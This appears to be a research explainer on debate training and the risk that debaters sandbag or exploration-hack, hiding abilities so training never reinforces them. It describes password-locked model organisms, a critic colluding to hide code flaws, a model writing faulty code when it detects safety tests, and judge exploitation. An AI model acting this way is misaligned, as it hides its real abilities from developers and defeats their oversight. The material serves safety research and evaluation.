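# Testing debate training against models that underperform on purpose

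## Debate training and the problem of debaters that hold back

Debate training is a form of reinforcement learning in which two AI models argue about a question and earn rewards according to a judge's verdict. It is meant to let people supervise systems whose work they cannot check directly. For example, someone who cannot tell whether a long proof is sound may still be able to follow a dispute about one line of it, if a capable opponent has picked out the line that matters. The safety arguments built on this method assume that both models argue as well as they can, but a model with a reason to hide an ability might not. Researchers have begun to test the assumption by building models that underperform on purpose and then training them through debate.

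### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate training in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI. In its simplest version, two agents see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss.

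In Irving and colleagues' running example, two agents debate where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent resigns because it believes no further statement would change the judge's mind. The judge never sees a full comparison of the two places. Irving and colleagues argue that a single line of argument can replace that comparison if both agents chose their best move at every step, much as an amateur can guess which of two Go professionals is stronger from the score of one game.

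They make the point more precise with an analogy from complexity theory. The judge is a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some power of the length of the question q. Working alone, H can settle only the questions in the class P. If one agent may offer a supporting statement x, H can settle any question that comes down to whether some x makes H(q, x) accept. These questions form the class NP. If an opponent may then reply with y, the first agent wins when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) holds, meaning that some x makes H accept whatever the reply. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

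The theorem requires optimal play. If the opponent skips the one reply that would have refuted a false answer x, x can win.

Whether debates between real models favour the truth has to be tested by experiment. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Where the claim holds, they hope that at equilibrium, when neither agent could win more often by changing its strategy, both agents will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible. In their small experiment, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier, and with six pixels its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

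Later work often gives the two agents different jobs. Brown, Kirch and colleagues, who ran the direct experiments on debaters that hold back in 2026, call the agent that acts first the proposer and the agent that responds the critic. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the same division in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both roles on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each exchange. If six favoured the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. With a critic, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Without one, it peaked early at 72.6%, then fell, and the model learned to fool the judge.

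### How reinforcement learning changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt, and reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities. The model writes many answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and the training algorithm changes the model's weights to make higher-reward answers more likely. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* gives expert iteration as the simplest such algorithm. In expert iteration, the model trains on the best answer from each batch of its own attempts, so it never learns from an answer better than those it wrote.

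Debate training cannot reinforce a behaviour that the model never produces. If a behaviour has probability p in each sample and training draws N samples, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a behaviour that occurs once in ten million samples, that chance is about 1% in a run of 100,000 samples. The same problem arises even when a model isn't holding back, if the task is too hard for it and every attempt fails, because there are then no successes to reinforce.

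Developers can sometimes avoid this difficulty by training the model to imitate good examples. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that this training makes the model perform as well as the examples, or as close to that level as it is able to imitate. But debate is meant for questions on which people cannot supply superhuman examples. Redwood Research therefore lists debate among the safety methods that depend on the model's own samples. As a partial remedy, it suggests that people add their own arguments to a debate between two models.

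### Sandbagging and exploration hacking

Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's real ability. A model might sandbag on a test of dangerous skills to avoid the restrictions that a high score would bring. Exploration hacking is sandbagging meant to influence training. In Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)*, Ryan Greenblatt defines it as intentionally giving very low probability to actions that would perform well, so that training never samples or reinforces them.

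Redwood Research illustrates the problem with a model that discovered an unknown vulnerability in Linux while learning from kernel code. Developers later reward the model for breaking into a Linux machine. If it consistently avoids using the vulnerability, it is never rewarded for using it, so training does not teach it to do so. Similarly, a critic in a debate could see a flaw and not mention it. In a companion post to their experiments, Brown, Kirch and colleagues describe a model that colludes with its debate partner so that training never teaches it to expose flaws it would rather hide, such as code vulnerabilities it intends to exploit later.

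Redwood Research expects exploration hacking to be easiest when the model already knows which action would earn the reward, and when that action is so unlike its usual behaviour that random variation will not produce it. On a multiple-choice question, a model that is holding back will still sometimes pick the right answer by chance. A critic that knows of one vulnerability in ten thousand lines of code can hold back more easily, because random sampling is very unlikely to produce an exact description of it.

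The zero-sum reward should help, since a critic that names a real flaw takes reward from the proposer. This protection is incomplete when both debaters are the same model under different prompts, as in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, because both then share any disposition to leave certain flaws alone. The two rewards also add up to the same total however good the debate was, so a pair of debaters that both hold back can look just like a pair that both do their best. Training can still correct the behaviour if a critic slips, mentions the flaw and wins, because the reward then strengthens its tendency to mention flaws. This depends on how often slips occur and whether the judge rewards them. Brown and colleagues suspected that debate would be unusually vulnerable to debaters that hold back, since its judges are weak and its rewards arrive only at the end of a long exchange.

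### The safety case and its first claim

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what such an argument would need to contain for a model trained through debate. They wrote it at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The hypothetical system is a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company, working in a sealed datacentre that the developers reset after each job, and the danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by producing false results. The argument has four key claims:

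1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, continued training keeps the error rate from drifting past a slightly larger bound ε.
4. At an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

The second claim describes only debaters that are in equilibrium, so if the first claim fails, the other three lose their support. Buhl and colleagues divide the first claim into three parts. The first part, which they would want proved, is that some pair of models can play the game near its equilibrium using realistic computing power. The second is that training has converged on a local equilibrium, a point from which further training brings little improvement. The third is that this local equilibrium is close to the global one, where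 neither debater could do substantially better by switching to any other policy, however different.

A developer can observe that training has converged when the rewards level off and the arguments look reasonable, but this takes some care because two debaters that improve at the same pace also produce a flat win rate. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each debater against versions of its opponent from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. The proposer stopped making consistent gains after about 40% of the training steps and the critic after about 25%, which is fair evidence that the run had settled. But every version came from the same run, so an argument that the model never tried is missing from all of them.

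The step from "training has converged" to "the debaters play near their best" therefore needs its own support. Buhl and colleagues first have to show that the training algorithm could find the global equilibrium in a reasonable time, and they offer only weak evidence for this, from much simpler games. They then propose that exploration hacking is the main reason training would settle somewhere else. They call this "mostly a hunch" and leave the evidence box blank. Training might also stall at a poor solution for ordinary reasons, or a very capable model might manipulate its own weight updates, though they think a slightly superhuman system could not do this.

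Last, the developer has to rule out exploration hacking. Here the evidence box does have a label, "exploration guarantees", which means evidence that the debaters are not passing up substantial reward by leaving strategies untried. There is no established method for producing this evidence. Buhl and colleagues write that they do not know how to obtain robust guarantees, and they call this a major gap in their argument.

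They are nonetheless optimistic about closing it, because an exploration guarantee is a narrower goal than detecting scheming. To detect scheming, a developer would first have to define it and then find signs of it in a model that may be concealing it. An exploration guarantee only has to establish whether the model could have used a higher-reward strategy and did not. This is useful only if the reward is sound, because more exploration against a bad judge finds more ways to fool the judge. A sound reward is far from assured. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic without a word limit won almost every debate by writing at length, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still lists judge exploitation as an open challenge.

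In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues had in mind an unpublished protocol in which one debater breaks a problem into smaller claims and the other assigns probabilities to them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) set out that protocol in June. The protocol targets obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither debater can feasibly locate, so it bears on the second key claim. Improving this kind of protocol doesn't close the gap in the first claim, because a debater engaged in exploration hacking can locate the error but keeps quiet about it.

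The gap has also become less hypothetical. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, with full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases as a process, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI's proposals concern reinforcement learning in general, so a developer who wanted to base a safety case on debate would still have to supply the missing guarantee.

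### Six ideas for an exploration guarantee

Buhl and colleagues list six early ideas, and they strongly expect that a working solution will need new techniques for looking inside models:

- Train a separate model to predict what further exploration would earn, and use it to estimate whether the debaters have exhausted the profitable options.
- Draw many answers from a trusted model and keep the best ones, as a way to estimate how much exploration the debaters should at least be capable of with more training.
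- Use formal explanations of the model's internal workings to predict whether training stopped because it reached equilibrium or because exploration failed.
- Use singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how training shapes a model's weights, to look for additional training data that would have an outsized effect on reward.
- Study model organisms to argue that exploration hacking is an unlikely failure for the model in question, for example because techniques that force exploration appear to work.
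- Train one debater further against the other while holding the other fixed, and see whether the fixed debater's reward falls.

The last two matter most for testing debate itself. Training against a fixed opponent follows from the definition of equilibrium. The developer freezes Alice and trains Bob further against her. If Alice already plays her best strategy, Bob should gain little from the extra training. If she has been holding back a stronger defence, Bob should be able to find a weakness, and her reward should drop. If her reward doesn't drop significantly, Buhl and colleagues would count that as evidence that Alice was not exploration hacking.

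This inference is weak because Bob is also a trained model. If he shares Alice's disposition, he may not exploit the opening she leaves, and her reward will hold steady even though she is holding back. A steady reward can also have a non-strategic cause. Kenton and colleagues ran a related experiment after noticing that their critic's reward levelled off early. They kept the proposer's solutions fixed and trained only the critic, using the correct answers to set its reward. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so accurately, so it was capable of the task. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict, progress was slow, and they suspect that the judge was hard to sway or the signal was noisy. A critic can evidently have an ability that debate fails to reward, without intending to hide it. A drop in Alice's reward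 is also ambiguous, since Bob may have found a trick that works on the judge.

Model organisms offer a way to calibrate tests of this sort. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given an unwanted behaviour in order to study it, much as biologists study a disease in mice. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built such organisms to find out whether language models can learn to resist reinforcement learning. When an ordinary model gets a modest score, researchers can't tell whether it has modest ability or is concealing what it can do. With a model organism, they have measured what it can do and have made it do less, so they can see how much of the difference a training method restores. If debate training fails to restore it, that is a concrete case of converged debaters not playing near their best. Success would be weaker evidence, because it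 would show only that debate overcame the particular kind of holding back that the researchers installed.

Kenton and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by instructing the proposer to give wrong final answers and then training it as usual. Accuracy started much lower but climbed to about the same peak as in runs without the instruction, and by the end the proposer simply solved the problems. In some early samples, it wrote that it was supposed to answer wrongly. Because accuracy rose, other early samples must have contained correct answers for training to strengthen, but a model skilled at exploration hacking would produce very few of these. Kenton and colleagues call the instruction "a relatively mild stress test" and leave misaligned behaviour that a model has learned in training to future work.

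A harder test uses a debater whose underperformance is in its weights, such as a model that shows its ability only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers know this model has an ability it doesn't show, so they can test whether debate training brings it out. They withhold the password, run the debates and measure the ability again.

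## Building a debater that underperforms on purpose

A debater has to work out the answer to the question, find flaws in its opponent's claims, and argue in a way the judge can follow. Researchers should hide one of these abilities and leave the others alone. If the model were bad at all three, a later improvement could come from any of them.

### Which ability to hide

The ability to answer correctly is the easiest one to train a model to hide, because researchers can use multiple-choice questions with an answer key. In the second of their two debate experiments, Brown and colleagues started both debaters from a model they had fine-tuned to argue convincingly for wrong answers to MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on many subjects. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, often on a small set of examples for it to imitate.) But this test isn't very specific to debate.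 Reinforcement learning with an answer key also rewards correct answers, so if the answers improve during debate training, the judge's verdicts may have been a good enough reward regardless of what the opponent contributed.

Debate depends more on the ability to find flaws than on the ability to answer exam questions, because the judge relies on the critic to name the error. A critic could answer every exam question correctly and still withhold the flaws it finds, so testing its answers would miss the problem.

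In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built locked models for a task of this kind. They had GPT-4 introduce errors into its own correct solutions to coding problems and explain the errors, which gave them 3,726 usable cases. Another model reads the broken program and writes a critique. The critique counts as valid if it is close enough to GPT-4's explanation, measured by the distance between numerical representations of the two texts. This makes scoring easy, but a critique that describes a different, real flaw can fail, and a vague critique on the right subject might pass.

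In their other experiment, Brown and colleagues used a simpler task, in which a fixed model makes a claim about an MMLU question, lying half the time, and the critic agrees or disagrees. Scoring is exact, but the critic can be right without locating any error, and random guessing is right half the time. Having the critic pick the faulty step from a short list would keep the scoring exact and come closer to a real debate.

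The ability to argue well is the hardest of the three to study. Researchers can't grade a persuasive speech against an answer key, so they can only measure how often the judge prefers the model to a fixed opponent. If the win rate rises during training, the hidden skill may have returned, or the model may have learned some other way to sway the judge, as the long-winded critic did in the early runs of Kenton and colleagues.

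Researchers also have to decide which questions the model underperforms on. If it underperforms only on a targeted set, such as health questions, they can compare its performance on those with its performance on all other questions. The model should be able to recognise easily which questions are targeted. When Greenblatt and colleagues gave separate groups of problems separate passwords, the locks worked less well, with higher scores than intended without the password and lower scores than intended with it. The effect was strongest when the groups were difficulty levels of mathematics problems, which are hard to tell apart. Brown and colleagues explain in their companion post that a model that misjudges borderline questions will sometimes perform well where it was meant to hold back, and reinforcement learning can build on those mistakes.

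### The password lock

*AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) was an early demonstration that language models can underperform deliberately. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) cites that work as evidence that frontier models can adjust their performance to approximate a less capable system. To test a training method, researchers also need to know exactly which capability the model is suppressing and to be able to restore it when they choose, and a password lock allows both.

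Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not supply the capability. For word translation, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary. A capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out.

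To create this situation, they train a model on two sets of examples at once:

D_lock = {(x, y) : x ∼ 𝒟, y ∼ π_weak(x)} ∪ {(pwd + x + pwd, y) : x ∼ 𝒟, y ∼ π_strong(x)}

Here x is a problem drawn from the distribution 𝒟 and y is an answer to it. In the first set, the prompt is the problem alone and the answer comes from a weak model, π_weak. In the second, the password pwd appears before and after the problem and the answer comes from a strong model, π_strong. Training adjusts the locked model's weights θ to minimise −Σ log π_θ(y | prompt), summed over both sets, which makes the listed answer to each prompt as probable as possible. Only the words of the answer count towards this sum. The one model therefore learns to answer the same problem badly without the password and well with it.

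For code critiques, the researchers made the strong model by further training a version of DeepSeek with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to write good critiques. The weak model began as Pythia-1B, which has one billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate the strong model, because otherwise it often made no meaningful attempt at the task. Finally, they trained a fresh copy of the seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on D_lock. Since this copy is the same size and type as the strong model, it can learn to match the strong answers as well as the weak ones.

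The researchers split the problems into separate sets, with 10% for training the weak model, 40% for installing the lock, 30% for later attempts to recover the ability and 20% for measurement. This way, a model can't score well just by repeating answers it saw while the lock was being installed. The researchers also put a wrong password into 80% of the weak examples. Otherwise, the model might have learned to perform well whenever the prompt contained any odd text.

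The choice of weak model determines the locked score and how often the locked model succeeds by luck. Those successes give reinforcement learning something to strengthen, so debate training will be much harder with a critic that has learned to imitate a model that never finds a flaw than with a critic that finds one flaw in ten.

The language and notation of a problem can serve as the password instead of a phrase. Greenblatt and colleagues also built a lock in which the model was strong on mathematics in English and weak on the same material in Spanish with a different notation. The lock can also cover only some problems. To build a debater that underperforms only on health questions, researchers could train it on weak answers to health questions without the password and strong answers to everything else, including health questions with the password. This extension would let them verify the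 hidden ability by supplying the password and use the non-health questions for comparison.

The main concern about realism is that the model may implement the password lock as a simple rule, such as "imitate the small model when there is no password", with no goal behind it. The lock is also only moderately durable, since reinforcement learning can often undo it when the weak answers are sometimes correct.

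### Other ways to install a lock

The simplest way to make a model underperform is to instruct it to. Researchers prompt the model to underperform on certain questions without changing its weights, so they can check that it still has the ability by deleting the instruction. Brown and colleagues combined this with fine-tuning in their two-debater experiment. The fine-tuned model answered wrongly on every subject, and during debate training they prompted it to always choose answer A on health questions and to answer normally on everything else. In some runs the prompt was a plain order, and in others it was part of a role in which the model was secretly misaligned.

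Models instructed to underperform do so inconsistently, and in the experiments of Jang and colleagues, instruction was the least durable way to make a model underperform. Adding worked examples of subtle underperformance to the prompt helped on one coding benchmark but not on another. The results are also hard to interpret. Every training prompt contains the instruction, so the model may improve because it learns to ignore it, and researchers would then learn little about a model that underperforms for another reason.

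A second method trains the model to follow the instruction even when it is absent from the prompt. For their single-critic experiment, Brown and colleagues told a model to be uncritical of health claims, collected its responses, and fine-tuned it on them with the instruction removed. The share of false health claims it rejected fell from 56% to 8%. Because the model wrote its own training text, the lock doesn't introduce another model's knowledge or style. The critic learned to defer to its opponent, and its training included no reasoning about being evaluated, so it is a better stand-in for a sycophantic model than for a scheming one. This lock lasted longer than a bare instruction, though training with a perfect judge gradually weakened it.

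This method has no password that restores the model's full ability. The 56% measures what the model could do before the lock, but fine-tuning can damage an ability as well as hide it. One way to tell which happened is to ask the locked critic the health questions directly, with no opponent's claim to defer to. If it still answers correctly, it has kept the knowledge it needs to reject the false claims.

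Some forms of underperformance are too intricate for a small model to produce on instruction, but researchers can train it on examples from a stronger model. Jang and colleagues wanted a coding model that writes faulty programs only when there are signs of a safety evaluation. They instructed a 480-billion-parameter model to produce examples of this behaviour, including its reasoning, then replaced the instruction with a harmless one and fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on the result. The sign was a line of code that loads software commonly used for safety tests. The fine-tuned model passed about 20% of test cases when that line was present and about 65% when it was absent, the same as before fine-tuning.

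Such a model does reason about whether to hold back, which brings it closer to the behaviour that worries researchers, but it copies this reasoning from what another model wrote under instruction. The copying left the locked model's general knowledge unchanged but made it worse at school-level mathematics problems, probably because it had taken on the stronger model's way of reasoning. With enough fine-tuning, this lock withstood reinforcement learning well.

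The fourth method is reinforcement learning with the goal reversed. Jang and colleagues rewarded a model for answers that were in the correct format but did badly on the task. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, they also rewarded a particular way of failing, such as always picking the shortest option. Brown and colleagues point out that the way of failing matters because a model that chooses a wrong answer on purpose must work out which answer is right, and may then give that answer by accident. A rule such as "always pick A" is easy to follow perfectly because the model doesn't need to know the right answer.

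Locks of this kind were durable, especially when the model followed a fixed rule. They take more work to make, since researchers need a working training run and a reliable score before they can reverse it. They are more realistic in one respect, because the model learned to underperform from its own attempts, as it might if holding back had once been rewarded. But the researchers chose the reward, and following a rule about the length of the options is not much like making a considered decision to hide knowledge. The equivalent for a critic would be to reward it for ignoring flaws in health claims and catching them everywhere else.

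These versions had no password either. Jang and colleagues' formal definition of exploration hacking allows two kinds of evidence that a model still has an ability: the model can succeed on a similar prompt, or it can succeed after a small change to its weights. A password is a convenient way to get the first kind. The second is harder to use because someone has to decide how small the change must be to count as uncovering the ability rather than teaching it.

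### What a usable organism must show

Jang and colleagues set out four properties that an organism of this kind should have:

- It resists reinforcement learning, so that its score stays well below its true ability. The same training must succeed on an unlocked model, or on the same model in another context, or else the flat score may only mean that the training was broken.
- It keeps the hidden ability, which researchers should ideally be able to confirm with a password or similar trigger.
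- It performs as well as before on unrelated tasks.
- It underperforms in a plausible way, for example by making mistakes that look like genuine inability.

The fourth property matters in debate because if a critic announced that it would not comment on health claims, the judge could penalise it immediately, and the experiment would mostly measure whether judges notice a refusal. Researchers can check for this property by reading a sample of transcripts and comparing the errors with those of an honest, weaker model. Taylor and colleagues trained a model with 70 billion parameters to imitate one with eight billion. One of the resulting models miscounted musical instruments in much the same way as the small model, but counted them correctly when given the password.

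The auditing game that Taylor and colleagues ran at the UK AI Security Institute provides a numerical rule for the second property. One team built models, some of which underperformed unless they received a password, and another team tried to identify them. A model could count as underperforming only if it scored at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one evaluation. The difference had to be replicable and statistically significant (p < 0.05 on McNemar's test at 100 samples). The password also had to contain no information or guidance that would help with the task, because otherwise a higher score might only reflect that help.

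McNemar's test suits this comparison because the model answers each question twice, once with the password and once without. Questions with the same result both times give no information about the difference. Let b be the number of questions the model gets right only with the password, and c the number it gets right only without it. If the password made no difference, b and c would behave like heads and tails in b + c tosses of a fair coin, and p is the probability that those tosses would split at least as unevenly as b and c did.

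An organism with a 10-point gap can therefore pass or fail. If b is 14 and c is 4, the exact two-sided p is about 0.03 and the organism passes. If b is 30 and c is 20, the gap is the same, but p is about 0.20 and the organism fails. In the second case, the model's answers change so often in both directions that the gap could easily be chance.

The game also required benign models to score no more than five points below the original models they came from on any evaluation in the game. Taylor and colleagues adopted this rule because they could not reliably tell whether a model with a lower score had lost an ability or was underperforming conditionally. Fine-tuning lowered the scores of two of their benign models by about ten points on a set of hacking challenges, so they left those combinations out of the game. A researcher building a debater can apply the same limit to non-targeted questions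 and to targeted questions with the password.

### A worked acceptance test

Suppose a team has built a critic to overlook flaws in health arguments unless it sees a password. Each test item is a four-line argument. The critic must name the false line or declare the argument sound, so there are five possible replies. The numbers below are invented.

The team starts with 400 flawed health arguments and removes those in which the original, unlocked model cannot find the flaw. A locked critic and an honest one would both fail on these items, so keeping them would dilute the result. Suppose there are 160 such items and the model guesses among the five replies. If the team asks about each item once, about 32 will pass the filter by luck. If it asks three times, rewording the argument each time, and requires three correct replies, only about one will pass (160 × 0.2³ ≈ 1.3). The stricter filter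 also discards some items whose flaw the model usually finds, but the 220 that remain are enough.

The filter must test the ability that the lock hides. Brown and colleagues asked their critic each question once, directly, and kept only the questions it answered correctly, so when the critic later agreed with a lie, it could usually have given the right answer. But even before locking, the model had rejected only 56% of the false health claims, so being able to answer a question evidently did not guarantee that it would contradict an opponent. A team that filtered on answers alone would overestimate how much ability there was to recover.

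The team then draws 100 of the 220 items and collects fresh replies from the locked critic, with and without the password:

| | Correct without password | Wrong without password |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with password | 27 | 63 |
| Wrong with password | 3 | 7 |

The critic scores 90% with the password and 30% without it, a gap of 60 points. With b at 63, c at 3 and p far below 0.05, it easily passes the numerical rule. The fresh replies matter because if the team had selected items by the locked critic's own replies with the password and then counted those replies again, the score with the password would have been 100% by construction.

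A wide gap also helps later, when the team measures how much of it debate training closes. A score of about 50% on 100 items has a standard error of five points. If the gap were only 10 points, that error would be half the gap, and the team couldn't tell a complete recovery from a partial one. With a 60-point gap, an error of about five points is less than a tenth of the gap. Taylor and colleagues' rule is enough to establish that a model is underperforming, but measuring recovery requires a larger gap or many more items.

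Next, the team gives the same 100 items to the original model. It scores 94% without the password and 93% with it, so the password doesn't appear to help. The locked critic's 90% is four points below the original model's 94%, which suggests that the critic kept most of its ability after locking.

The team also needs health arguments that are sound, because a critic that finds fault with everything would do well on flawed ones by accident. The critic accepts 91 of 100 sound arguments with the password and 95 without it. The higher number is what one would expect from a critic that overlooks flaws.

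100 non-targeted questions are too few to enforce a five-point limit. If two models differ on a fifth of the questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 4.5 points, nearly as large as the limit. With 1,000 questions it falls to about 1.4 points. Suppose the original model scores 82% on 1,000 non-targeted questions and the locked critic scores 81%. The 95% interval for the change runs from a gain of about two points to a loss of about four, so the critic passes because even the larger loss is within the limit.

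Finally, the team trains both the locked critic and the original model with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the answer key to set the reward. How much the critic should resist this training is a matter of judgement. If it recovers completely after a few steps, almost any reward would have unlocked it, so a success for debate would be weak evidence that debate works. If it never improves under any reward, debate will fail too, and the team will learn nothing about debate in particular. A team can address this by making several organisms with locks of different strength. Jang and colleagues used the same procedure to produce a weak lock after 40 steps of fine-tuning and a strong one after 180.

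## What ordinary training recovers from locked models

Before crediting debate with restoring a locked model's ability, researchers need a baseline for how much of it returns with the best possible training signal, either correct examples to imitate or rewards based on an answer key. On the locks tried so far, results have ranged from complete recovery after one example to no recovery after hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning.

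Recovery is the share of the gap between locked and full performance that an intervention closes. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, write it as

R = (a_after − a_locked) / (a_full − a_locked)

where each a is an accuracy. R is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the gap has closed. The invented critic in the worked example above scored 30% without its password and 90% with it, so a rise to 60% would give R = 0.5.

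### Training on correct examples

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on five tasks: writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, answering MMLU questions, critiquing faulty code, and a toy task of applying functions to numbers. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct demonstrations without using the password. When the answers were long texts, one demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 worked little better than four. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Its answers are single letters, so each demonstration carries less information and is easier to memorise.

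One example can't teach a model to program. It presumably returns the model to a way of answering it already had, which is easy if the lock is a thin layer on top of an intact ability. Greenblatt and colleagues tested how much of this ease came from adding the lock late, by fine-tuning. They trained very small models, with 18 million parameters, to apply sequences of functions to four numbers. Without the password, the models had to treat 16 of the 32 functions as if they did nothing. Some models were locked from the start of training, and others learned all the functions first and were locked afterwards. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though still only a small number of demonstrations. Late locking therefore explains some of the ease, at least in tiny models on an artificial task.

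On the code-critique task, which comes closest to a debater's job, correctness rose after a few demonstrations but levelled off well below the score with the password. The demonstrations were GPT-4's explanations of the errors it had put into the code, and Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the locked model could not imitate these explanations closely. With the password, the locked model had learned to reproduce a strong model's critiques. They point out that the strong model got some of its skill from reinforcement learning, which worked better on this task than imitating the reference critiques. When they used the strong model's own critiques as demonstrations, correctness came very close to the ceiling.

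A developer who suspects a real model of holding back has no such strong model to copy from. They would see the critic improve and then level off, and could easily mistake that level for its full ability. In a debate experiment, the critic's score with the password is the right ceiling, because a critic trained on people's critiques may fall short of that score for reasons unrelated to the lock.

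In the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues tried training much larger models on a single demonstration. Two of the five models in the final game underperformed. Cedar did so on many tasks, and Oak only on hacking challenges that required tools. In the first phase, the auditors could prompt the models and inspect their internals but not train them, and they concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. In the second phase, the auditors fine-tuned each suspect model for many passes on one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem, and kept the version that scored highest on the evaluation. This raised Cedar's score above its score with the password on every task they tried, and they correctly changed their verdict.

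The auditors ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues later found that one demonstration would have raised its score by 35 percentage points. Oak's password raises it by only 13, so R is about 2.7. Training must have improved Oak's handling of the task in a way the password did not, for example by showing it a better approach or a format to follow.

Benign models improved too. One gained 10 points on expert-level science questions, and the small reference model that the auditors knew to be honest gained 10 points on reasoning puzzles. At tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always made the same moves and the models could copy the demonstrated game. Keeping the best-scoring version also favours versions that scored well by luck. A single demonstration removed the underperformance in both sandbaggers, but the method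 was prone to false alarms when used to detect underperformance.

### Training on one task to restore another

People often can't produce good demonstrations for the questions they care most about, so they would like to train on easier ones and have the improvement carry over. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations from one part of the locked material and measuring performance on the rest. Recovery carried over fully between areas of mathematics. It also carried over between mathematics and code in a model locked on both, and between groups of MMLU subjects, though less evenly. Recovery spread between the MMLU groups even when each had its own password. They tentatively suggest that being right in general remains more salient to the model than being right about a particular subject, such as biology.

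Taylor and colleagues saw the same spread across tasks in Cedar. Training on a transcript of one science question raised its score on the hacking challenges by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41 points, to 100%. Training on tic-tac-toe was the exception and did not significantly improve any other task. In Oak, almost nothing carried over to other tasks. Training on a reasoning-puzzle transcript raised its score on the puzzles by seven points but did not change its score on the hacking challenges.

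The two models probably differ because they already behaved differently on the training task. Cedar was underperforming on the science questions as well as on the hacking challenges, so the demonstration corrected its underperformance on the questions, and the correction spread to the challenges. The models that Greenblatt and colleagues trained were also locked on both the training and the testing material. Even when they left one category out of the locking data, the lock spread to it. Oak was not deliberately underperforming on the reasoning puzzles, so training on the transcript had no underperformance to correct.

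Other differences might contribute. Taylor and colleagues used one transcript, while Greenblatt's team used 512. Oak's lock also depends on how the prompt indents its list of tools, and a puzzle without tools has no such list. Training a model like Oak on several hundred demonstrations of tasks it already does honestly would help to separate these explanations. Until someone runs that test, a critic that overlooks flaws only in health arguments is best treated as a case like Oak. Debates on history or physics would reward it for behaviour it already shows and might leave the health lock in place.

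A related method, anti-refusal training, teaches a model to comply with harmful requests in the hope that it will also stop underperforming on other tasks. Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) used it successfully on password-locked models. When Taylor and colleagues tried it, refusals fell almost to zero, but the sandbagging models did not improve and their scores on most tasks dropped. They note that earlier studies often used requests much closer to the evaluation tasks. This fits the Oak result, where the training also had little to do with the behaviour it was supposed to remove.

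### Rewards without examples

Debate training gives a model verdicts but no demonstrations, so experiments that used only rewards are a closer guide to it. Greenblatt and colleagues rewarded a locked model with 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each incorrect one. Their main method was expert iteration, in which the model answered 640 problems in each of 50 rounds and trained on its best 64 answers from each round. They also used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two of its own answers. In each of the 12 rounds of the iterated version, the model gave two answers to each of 1,100 problems and trained only on pairs with one right and one wrong answer. Expert iteration used 32,000 graded answers in total, and iterated direct preference optimisation used 26,400.

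Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques, as long as the locked model was imitating a good enough weak model. On competition mathematics, the weak model, Pythia-1B, was so poor that the locked model imitating it rarely produced a correct solution, and reinforcement learning did worse. The researchers also made models that, without the password, imitated a fixed random distribution over words and symbols. Reinforcement learning could not find good answers to strengthen in these models.

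How much expert iteration can recover depends heavily on how often the locked model is right at the start. If it is right 10% of the time, a round of 640 attempts contains about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the whole training set. At 1%, the round contains about six, and wrong answers chosen at random fill the other 58 places. Correct answers are still ten times as common in the training set as in the model's attempts, so the model can improve. At 0.1%, more than half of the rounds contain no correct answer at all.

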